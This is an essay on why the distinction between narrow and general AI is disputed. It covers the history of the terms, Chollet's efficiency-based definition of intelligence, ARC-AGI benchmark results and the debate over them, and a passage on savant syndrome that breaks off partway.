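# Narrow and general intelligence: why the distinction is disputed, and what the savant comparison shows

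## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and where the two labels came from

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is an AI system that performs only one task or a small family of tasks, no matter how well it performs them. A chess program is the usual example. General intelligence is the ability to succeed at, or to learn, a wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with that ability, and most writers use the term to mean a machine that matches people on most cognitive tasks.

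Philosophers and AI researchers have criticized these two labels for opposing reasons, and an old comparison of narrow AI with savants (people with a developmental condition or a brain injury who have one outstanding skill) recurs in their arguments. Some of the disagreement arose because several people introduced the labels for different purposes, and "general" in particular has never had a single meaning.

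### Generality as the original aim

The founders of the field aimed for more than narrow systems. In the funding proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, they conjectured that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Shadbolt, 2022, *From So Simple a Beginning*).

A year later Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleagues proposed a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). They represented a problem as turning one expression into another using a fixed set of rules. The program broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each one. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, GPS solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and sums such as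 DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit.

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was less general than its name suggested. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, credited GPS as the first system to separate its handling of goals and subgoals from any particular subject matter. But he judged it a failure as a general problem solver, arguing that most problems do not take the form of transforming expressions and that rules for transforming expressions cannot easily hold most of the knowledge a solver needs. Pennachin and Goertzel add that GPS did not learn.

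McCarthy's verdict comes from *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. He gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture under that title but never published it, because he could not get his thoughts into satisfactory written form. The published text is a "postscript" from 1986, in which he admits that the problem of generality "is almost as unsolved as ever". He describes two symptoms of the problem. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the whole program, beginning with the data structures. Nobody knew how to build a database of common sense that any program could consult for facts about, say, moving objects around or buying and selling.

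McCarthy thought the second problem was the key one, and his examples show why it was hard. Suppose someone writes down that birds can fly. With some care, they can add exceptions for penguins and dead birds, but then somebody else thinks of a bird with its feet encased in concrete. McCarthy saw promise in a kind of logic that lets a program assume a normal case until it has reason not to, but he wrote that even with this logic the common-sense database "still seems elusive".

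### Programs for one domain

By 1986 most of the field had turned away from general intelligence. The British mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had largely failed to meet its "grandiose objectives", and by then the American defence research agency DARPA had cut its AI funding well below its 1960s level. Open Philanthropy (2016) reviewed past forecasts and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term prospect. When excitement about AI returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow purposes.

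These programs were expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chain the rules together to reach a conclusion. One of Shadbolt's examples is a rule that a patient whose white blood cell count is below 2,500 has a low count; a diagnosis combines many such steps. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was the best-known advocate of the approach. According to Dreyfus (1998), in *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Feigenbaum proposed that researchers give up on capturing general intelligence and build systems that act like experts in narrow domains. MYCIN, which identified the bacteria behind infections, and DENDRAL, which analysed spectrographic data, were early successes, and companies later used expert systems in medicine, aerospace, manufacturing and logistics.

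Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of rule-based AI, held that MYCIN and DENDRAL worked only because their domains did not require common sense. Even McCarthy, who spent his career trying to express knowledge in logic, found that MYCIN lacked common sense. It had many rules for inferring a bacterium from symptoms and laboratory results, but it could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow within the body, or represent any process that takes time.

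McCarthy uses canning as an example. He counts a sealed container as sterile when every bacterium inside has died. A rule-based system like MYCIN can apply that definition only by filling in the names of particular bacteria. It therefore cannot work out that heating a sealed jar will sterilise it, because that conclusion is about all the bacteria in the jar, and nobody has listed them.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, made the same complaint by comparing programs with children. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, he recalls that early programs did advanced things first. One proved theorems in Euclidean geometry about as well as a superior high school student. Another, by James Slagle, solved symbolic calculus problems well enough for an A in MIT's first-year course. By 1980 there were thousands of programs, each good at some specialised kind of problem, but none could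 do what a typical five-year-old can. Minsky concluded that it may have been a mistake to work so much on "advanced" tasks, since geometry has few assumptions and a clear logic, unlike the problems any child can solve.

His most telling example is a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in the mid-1960s. It read algebra problems in English, such as ones beginning "Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father", turned the sentences into equations and solved them. Most high school students find such problems hard. But the program could do nothing with sentences that had any other kind of meaning. This sharp failure when a task departs slightly from what a system was built or trained for is usually called brittleness.

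It is less clear how much brittleness contributed to the decline of expert systems. Shadbolt attributes the later disenchantment with them to inflated expectations and the difficulty of maintaining large systems of rules. Brittleness may have been part of the maintenance problem, because engineers had to write another rule for each case that nobody had foreseen.

### Who named them

Researchers were familiar with the distinction well before they settled on names for its two halves. Writers usually cite the definition of "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, applied the term to AI that performs "a useful and specific function" that once required human intelligence, and performs it at least as well as people did. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this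 definition emphasizes the specific function. Calling an AI narrow in this sense does not imply that it performs poorly.

The term "narrow AI" was probably coined before 2005, though. In a 1991 interview, revisited in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, Kurzweil already spoke of systems that emulate human intelligence "within a narrow domain". In a talk published as Goertzel (2007), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books, but didn't say which. Goertzel's account of choosing a book title in about 2002 suggests that Kurzweil was by then using the term as an opposite of "strong AI".

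"Artificial general intelligence" became the name of a field with that book. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He remembers the book as being published in 2005. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, which has been kept up to date since, gives 2006, and a library record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* gives 2007.

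Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had used the phrase before Legg, in 1997. Goertzel learned of this some years later and knows of no earlier use. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, was writing about arms races, and his definition fits that purpose. It covers machines that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. Gubrud's test was therefore whether the machine could replace people, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a name for a research programme. They presented AGI as the original goal of the whole field, which most researchers had dropped because it was so hard.

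### Weak and strong AI

"Narrow" and "general" AI are often confused with "weak" and "strong" AI, terms the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. He used "weak AI" for the claim that computer programs are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would actually have a mind.

How many tasks a machine can do is a separate question from whether it has a mind. A machine might do every job that people do without having a mind, and a creature might have one even if it could do only one thing. Gubrud did not require his systems to be "conscious", only to be able to do the work.

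Other writers were less careful to keep the two distinctions separate. By Goertzel's account, Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI and made "narrow AI" its opposite. Goertzel disliked "strong AI" partly because Searle had already given it another meaning, and partly because its natural opposite is "weak", which would needlessly insult people who build very strong chess programs. Yet the chapter he wrote with Pennachin defines AGI as software that solves varied problems in varied domains and also controls itself, with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Whether a program has worries is the kind of question Searle raised, and a definition of generality does not need to address it.

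### The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence

Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, popularised a picture of AI progress as a rise through three levels. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this picture in order to criticise it. The lowest level is narrow AI, the next is AGI, at about the human level, and the highest is superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

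The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. It evaluated between 100 and 200 million positions per second and used rules of thumb to decide which lines of play were worth searching. After playing it the year before, Kasparov had written that he could sense "a new kind of intelligence across the table". But Shadbolt notes that applying the work on Deep Blue to another task proved much harder than winning at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say the same of narrow systems in general, pointing out that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall and that a self-driving car could not submit a legal move if shown a chessboard.

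It is a little strange to rank Deep Blue below people on a ladder of intelligence, given that it beat the best of them at chess. Bostrom acknowledged that machines and animals already outdo people in narrow domains, citing pocket calculators and bats, which interpret sonar better than we do. These rank low because each does so little else. Height on the ladder therefore mixes two quantities, how many things a system can do and how well it does them. Goertzel says that he has formally separated the two, as "generality of intelligence" and "degree of intelligence". When they are treated separately, it is no longer obvious that all systems can be ranked in a single order.

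People who use the two labels also disagree about whether narrow AI can develop into general AI. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them. Goertzel, in his 2007 talk, denied that narrow programs lead to general ones, and said that how little they had contributed to general AI was one of the big lessons of the field's history. The reason he and Pennachin give is that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole. The dispute is therefore over whether "narrow" and "general" describe stages of one development or something closer to two kinds of machine.

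### Three senses of "general"

These authors also mean different things by "general", and three senses are worth keeping apart.

One meaning of "general" is range, so a system is general if it performs many different tasks. Gubrud's definition fits this meaning, as does Bostrom's description of machines that could "substitute for humans across the board". Google DeepMind also used it in 2025 when it described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

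A system may also be general because it can learn to do well at tasks it could not do before. Goertzel used the word in this sense in 2007. He wanted a machine that could pick up a new game from examples and figure out the rules on its own, much as a person who moves to another country learns the language and customs. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field likewise defines AGI as including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

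Finally, "general" can refer to a single ability that underlies many performances, a sense that comes from psychology. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and a single statistical dimension, the general factor or *g*, accounts for much of the variation. Goertzel counts the echo of *g* among the strengths of the name "AGI", and Wang says that *g* inspired the concept. But *g* describes how people differ, so using it to support a claim about what is inside a machine requires further argument.

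Range, the ability to learn, and a single underlying ability don't always occur together. A phone with a thousand separate programs has range, but it doesn't need to learn anything, and no single ability underlies what it does. A newborn child can do almost nothing but will learn a great deal. The General Problem Solver (GPS) applied one method to every problem, which is something like a single underlying ability, but its range was small and it never learned.

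Wang finds that AGI researchers use several standards even for range alone. A general system might be one that can solve every problem that people can solve, or every problem that any computer could solve in principle, or it might only have to be able to *try* any problem that it can represent. He says critics prefer to attack a machine that "can solve all problems", which no AGI project has proposed. In 2007, he and Goertzel made the weaker claim that a general system "has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience".

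Critics dispute both labels and the line between them. Some deny that a narrow skill is intelligence at all, including the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Others deny that anything is general, because every mind, including the human mind, handles some kinds of problems well and others badly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that breadth is a matter of degree along so many dimensions that any single scale or threshold for it would be arbitrary.

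## The argument that narrow intelligence is a contradiction in terms

Some critics of the term "narrow AI" object to the word "intelligence" in it. A chess program has a skill, they say, and a skill is a different thing from intelligence, so "narrow intelligence" makes no more sense than "married bachelor". In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to deal with situations that one was not prepared for.
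2. A narrow system has only a prepared skill, which its makers gave it by programming it or training it for its task.
3. Therefore a narrow system has no intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises.

Few writers say outright that narrow intelligence is a contradiction in terms. American Scientist's *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019) comes close. It lists machines that recognise speech, win chess matches, diagnose diseases and drive cars, and says that none of them is "the slightest bit intelligent". But this is a judgement about machines that existed in 2019, and a contradiction in terms would mean that no narrow system could ever be intelligent.

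Other writers supply only a premise of the argument. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo, paraphrasing McCarthy, described AI as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Erik Larson, a writer on AI, recommends the same definition in Mind Matters' *The Fiction of Generalizable AI*. This definition is close to the claim that intelligence means coping with tasks one has not been prepared for, but it describes what the field should aim for. Someone could accept that aim and still call a machine that falls short of it intelligent to some degree.

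### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the argument its most detailed basis. Chollet first objects to measuring progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games, because a developer can get a high score at almost any task by building in knowledge of it, which he calls priors, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data, which he calls experience.

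OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, gained its skill through experience. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but once OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. Skill can also come from priors. If an engineer writes a chatbot by typing in an answer to every expected question, Chollet says, the intelligence is in the engineer's work, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which somebody writes a proof.

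He therefore defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors, its experience and the "generalisation difficulty" of the tasks, roughly how much the test differs from the training.

One of his examples illustrates generalisation difficulty. A program must label points on a line as true or false. In training, it is given −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed, although it would be longer.

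Chollet makes this exact with algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output:

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution)

The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns the training solution into one good enough for the test. The ratio is 0 if the training solution already works and 1 if it is no help at all. A second, "developer-aware" version also lets that program use everything the system contained before training began, so knowledge that the developer built in makes the task count as less difficult.

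Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence, weighted by how much we value the task:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs both reach 90 per cent on a task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. Assume a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and no priors for either program. For simplicity, count each example as one unit of experience, although Chollet counts the useful new information in it. The fast learner then scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.045, and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 10,000 = 0.000045. The two would tie on a test of skill, but the fast learner scores 1,000 times higher on Chollet's measure.

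Now suppose the fast learner's developer had built in knowledge worth 9,990 examples. The fast learner's priors and experience would then total 10,000, the same as the slow learner's. But it would score lower than the slow learner, because the built-in knowledge also reduces the developer-aware difficulty. If that difficulty drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the fast learner scores a fifth of what the slow learner does. A program with the whole solution built in scores close to zero, however well it performs.

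Nobody can calculate these values exactly for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job. Chollet hoped that researchers would find workable approximations. He also sorted systems informally by how far they can generalise:

| Degree of generalisation | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that goes through every possibility |
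| Local | New cases of a known task | A program that tells unfamiliar cats from unfamiliar dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many domains | People |

In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI arguably fell short of broad generalisation, and he reserved the word "intelligence" for extreme generalisation. He also held that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. This seems to be the argument that narrow intelligence is a contradiction in terms, though he did not state that conclusion.

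But Chollet's theory allows for narrow intelligence. He says that general intelligence is a spectrum and always relative to a scope, meaning a set of tasks. His formula works for a small scope as well as for a large one. A system that learned very efficiently, but only within one family of card games, would get a positive value for that family and so count as a narrow intelligence.

Chollet also denies that his is the "one true" definition. He chose it because it would be useful for research, but a definition's usefulness cannot show that people who use the word differently are contradicting themselves.

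### Wang's definition: adapting with too little knowledge

An older definition comes from Pei Wang, who counts a system that processes information as intelligent if it can "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (2014) dates the first version of this definition to 1995, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the wording above from a paper Wang published in 2019.

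*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what "insufficient" involves. The system must be finite, with limited storage and limited time to process information. It must also work in real time and be open, which means that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it. The system adapts by using past experience to predict what will happen and by dividing its resources among unlimited demands.

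*On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that adaptation in this sense is more about effort than success. A system that makes the best use of what little it knows is intelligent even if it fails. Chollet's formula, by contrast, counts only training that ends in a sufficient level of skill. On both accounts, a program that sorts lists by a fixed procedure is not intelligent, because its programmer gave it everything it needs and it has nothing to adapt to.

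Wang's definition supports the contradiction argument only if a narrow system cannot be open, and that depends on what counts as a task. The makers of a chess program specified its task in advance if the task is chess, but not if each new position is a task. A system could also learn only about the weather in one valley, with little memory, no fixed list of what might happen and forecasts due every hour. It would adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources and still be very narrow.

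### Cases that test the premises

Both premises depend on what "prepared" means, so it helps to try them on particular machines, beginning with the most thoroughly prepared.

A lookup table stores an output for each input on a list. It seems to have no intelligence at all, as the argument predicts. Chollet considers a slightly better table, which responds to an unfamiliar input with the output stored for the most similar input. This table can generalise a little, and adding entries never increases that ability. But with enough entries, it could master any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. A machine that only looks things up could therefore score highly at a complicated game.

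*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also denies that a large random table is intelligent, but for a different reason. On its definition, intelligence depends on whether an adaptive system's internal structure, learned or evolved, helps it predict events, choose better actions and recover from disturbances. A random table fails this test because it is useless. Being stored in advance would not be enough to disqualify it.

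In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of the lookup table. He imagined programmers who list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The list would be too long for anyone to build the machine, but Block needed it only as a thought experiment. He concluded that the machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

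Block was attacking the view that behaviour alone settles whether something is intelligent. His machine is also a problem for the contradiction argument, because it can talk about anything that people can talk about and so is not narrow. If it has no intelligence, that must be because somebody prepared all its answers, and the range of subjects they cover makes no difference. Being narrow is therefore different from having prepared answers, and the argument needs a reason to think that the systems people call narrow AI always have both properties.

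A chess engine is a less clear case. By the middle of a serious game, the position is often one that neither the engine nor its makers have seen before, and the engine still finds a good move. Chollet would not count this as generalisation if the engine could examine every possible continuation, as a tic-tac-toe program can. But chess has too many continuations for that, so the engine has to rely on estimates that may be wrong. Even so, Chollet places Deep Blue among systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge.

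This verdict makes sense if "prepared" means prepared for the game. Deep Blue's engineers knew it would play chess, but not which positions it would face. But a person who has studied chess for years also meets new positions with a prepared method, and we call finding the right move intelligent. Someone who wants to exclude the engine has to explain why a new game counts as novel but a new position doesn't. I can't find a reason in the premises, and Chollet's table of degrees suggests that novelty has no single starting point.

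AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a harder case for the argument because nobody taught it any strategy. It started with the rules of a game, played random moves at first, and improved by playing against itself. The same method produced programs of championship strength in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), although DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

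Chollet's theory separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. One of his examples of a learning system is a training method for game-playing networks. By this distinction, AlphaZero's finished chess network is a skill with no intelligence of its own, while the method that trained it has some. The method's intelligence is limited, because it needed about 44 million games to learn chess and its scope was small. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no use for it outside board games, though DeepMind has since adapted it to other problems, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

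AlphaZero's training method therefore looks like a counterexample to the premise that a narrow system has only a prepared skill. DeepMind did prepare it for a type of game, in which both players see the whole board and the rules are known. But by that standard people are prepared too, since Chollet himself thinks that evolution equipped us with assumptions about objects, numbers and space. The argument therefore supports only a more modest claim, that a finished skill which no longer changes is not intelligence. Many narrow systems have only such a skill, but a system can be narrow and still learn.

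### Objections from ordinary use, and the "AI effect"

People call crows and octopuses clever without supposing they could learn algebra. McCarthy allows for this in his definition, included in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by attributing "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence to people, many animals and some machines. A defender of the argument might reply that a clever animal copes with unfamiliar situations within its own way of life. That is probably true, but a defender who says so concedes that something can be both narrow and intelligent.

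Chollet thinks ordinary speech is a poor guide to what counts as intelligence. People readily see intelligence in tool use, which resembles what humans do, and rarely see it in an octopus's camouflage, which is complex and adaptable but unlike anything human. He may be right, but whether a phrase is a contradiction in terms depends on what its words mean, so a critic who sets aside their ordinary meaning can't accuse ordinary speakers of contradicting themselves.

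Definitions based on achieving goals raise a similar problem. McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed some 70 definitions and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under such definitions, a chess program can have a little intelligence because it achieves one goal in one environment.

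Chollet answers that developers can produce this kind of success with enough training data or built-in knowledge. That is a good reason not to treat success as evidence that a system can learn other things, but it does not prove that "intelligence" means the ability to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his paper, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to that alone.

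The best-known complaint against the argument is that its supporters keep changing what they count as intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics responded that it wasn't thinking. This pattern is called the "AI effect". TechTarget gives the example of optical character recognition, which converts printed text into digital text. It counted as advanced AI a few decades ago, but people no longer regard it as AI.

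Chollet replies that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. People have to learn chess, using abilities that would also serve for many other things, so in people, skill at chess is evidence of intelligence. A machine may have acquired the same skill in another way. Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. He was right about people, but engineers later found a way to win without most of these. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise hold that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broader capacities. Larson, in Mind Matters' *Part 2* (2025), goes further and calls the supposed AI effect a statement of the "radical difference between minds and machines".

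Chollet's explanation is convincing for chess. It would be less convincing if critics decided only after each success that the task had never needed intelligence. They can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what kind of success would count, as Chollet did by publishing a test along with his definition.

### What happened when the definition became a test

The test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with three attempts to draw the result exactly. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle, or pick out the shape that appears most often.

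The design follows from the definition. The tasks rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, so nobody benefits from having studied. Each task comes with only a few examples, which limits how much experience a test-taker can gain from it. All 1,000 tasks are different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.

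At first the results fitted his view of machine learning well. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that by early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, while the best ARC score was still about 34 per cent.

Systems improved when they began to do more computation on each new problem. In the 2024 competition the best score rose to 53.5 per cent, with methods that kept training a model during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, also did much better than earlier language models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes these models as the first language-model systems with more than zero "fluid intelligence", the ability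 to reason about unfamiliar problems.

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its tasks take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original tasks, and the best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent. A survey of work on the tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Chollet wanted to measure efficiency, and a ranking by accuracy alone would not show these differences.

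Keeping tasks private also gave less protection than he had hoped. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training had evidently included plenty of ARC material, so some of its score may have come from experience with similar puzzles.

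ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal without instructions. Each game has several levels that build on earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs the first time it plays a game. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent. A cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the score, and later levels count for more. This is the ARC test closest to Chollet's definition, because it gives little credit to a machine that wins by trying everything.

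The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not complete every one. When the test came out, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

In the foundation's early trials, researchers built a "harness", the software that connects a model to the games, with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The extra skill had come from the researchers' preparation and did not transfer to the other game.

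Six months after the test's launch, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's new model had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness. This harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes a model writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories.

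TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set the 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. The harness matters a great deal. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result without the adapter.

OpenAI had already made a case for retaining a model's reasoning. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game with software that does this, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Retaining reasoning is different from the trial in which researchers supplied a strategy for particular games. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and it is hard to see why a fair test should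 not let a machine do the same. The Standard harness is still better for comparing companies, and the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent does not depend on the adapter.

Astra was also efficient by the test's measure, the number of actions taken. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

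People are still far cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, while human participants received about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Chollet's formula leaves out the cost of computing, though he mentioned in 2019 that it could be added.

The foundation calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says it made clear at the launch that mastering the test would not prove this. Its reason is that the games are small and fully predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most of what people deal with. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still treated Astra's scores as the record. It reported a bolder claim from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested that people may one day look back on this model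 as the moment when AGI arrived.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The foundation itself had warned that a developer could train a model on thousands of imitation games, and its report on Astra does not discuss what OpenAI used in training. Still, Larson's statement in May 2025 that progress toward real generalisation was "nil" is no longer tenable, because Astra worked out the rules and goals of games that nobody had explained to it, usually in fewer moves than people needed.

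Supporters of the contradiction argument can fairly reject the charge that no success would ever satisfy them, because they named a test in advance and a machine has now done well on it. But ARC-AGI-3 measures only the ability to learn one kind of game. A system could be very good at learning unfamiliar grid games and hopeless at learning anything else. It would handle situations nobody had prepared it for, as the first premise requires, and it would still be narrow.

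## What savants can do, and what explains it

Writers on intelligence have long cited savants as people with one outstanding skill and little general ability. Psychologists have tested that description in experiments, many of them on people who can name the weekday of a date decades away. The skill is usually real, but savants vary a great deal in general ability, and this seems to affect how good they become at the skill.

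### The term and the objections to it

The British physician John Langdon Down used the term "idiot savant" (French for "learned idiot") in 1887. He had known about ten young people with unusual powers of memory, drawing, music or arithmetic. Down usually gets the credit for the term, but *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants* (Straus, 2014) traces it to the physician Édouard Séguin, who in 1870 called such skill "the useless protrusion of a single faculty".

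"Idiot" was then a medical category. By the mid-twentieth century it meant a person with an IQ below 25, and most savants scored well above that, so "idiot savant" was inaccurate as well as insulting. "Autistic savant" does not work as a general name either, because by the usual estimate about half of savants are not autistic. Most researchers now say "savant syndrome", which Straus credits to the American psychiatrist Darold Treffert.

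The newer term has critics too, including autistic people. Straus, a music theorist who writes from the viewpoint of disability studies, objects that "syndrome" turns a skill into a symptom. He adds that the term implies the skill is astonishing in such a person, which makes sense only if the person is assumed to be generally deficient, whereas everybody is good at some things and worse at others. Most autistic people pursue some interests intensively, and in his view others call them savants only if they are very good at one that society values, such as music. He would drop the category and speak of "autistic people who are good at things".

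Straus also thinks that showmen and scientists have exaggerated what savants do. Thomas Wiggins, a blind pianist born into slavery in Georgia in 1849, toured as a man who could play any piece after hearing it once. Anna Tutein, a pianist who worked with him in the 1880s, wrote that she taught him compositions eight or ten measures at a time and often had to play one fifty times before he knew it.

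But his proposed replacement, "autistic people who are good at things", leaves out people who acquired a savant skill through illness or injury, so researchers still need a word for the wider group that includes them. Treffert (2014) lists examples, including an eight-year-old boy who began calendar calculating after surgeons removed the left half of his brain, and 12 people with dementia who developed skills in art or music.

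### How common savant skills are

Savant skills usually involve music, art, arithmetic, calendar calculation or memory for facts. Stephen Wiltshire, who is autistic, draws detailed cityscapes from memory. Pring describes Nadia, an autistic girl who had no language but began to draw with exceptional skill at three and a half.

Estimates of how many autistic people have such a skill differ widely. *The savant syndrome* (Treffert, 2009) gives a rate of as many as one in ten, close to the figure Bernard Rimland obtained from a survey of parents in 1978. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) puts it at up to 37 per cent, citing *Savant skills in autism* (Howlin, Goode and colleagues, 2009).

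Howlin and colleagues studied 137 autistic people and asked parents about skills that were outstanding both for the person and compared with the general population. Even this one study has produced several rates for such skills. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur and colleagues, 2015) lists 25.8 per cent of the 93 participants covered by parents' reports, and 28.5 per cent of all 137 when high scores on parts of an IQ test also counted.

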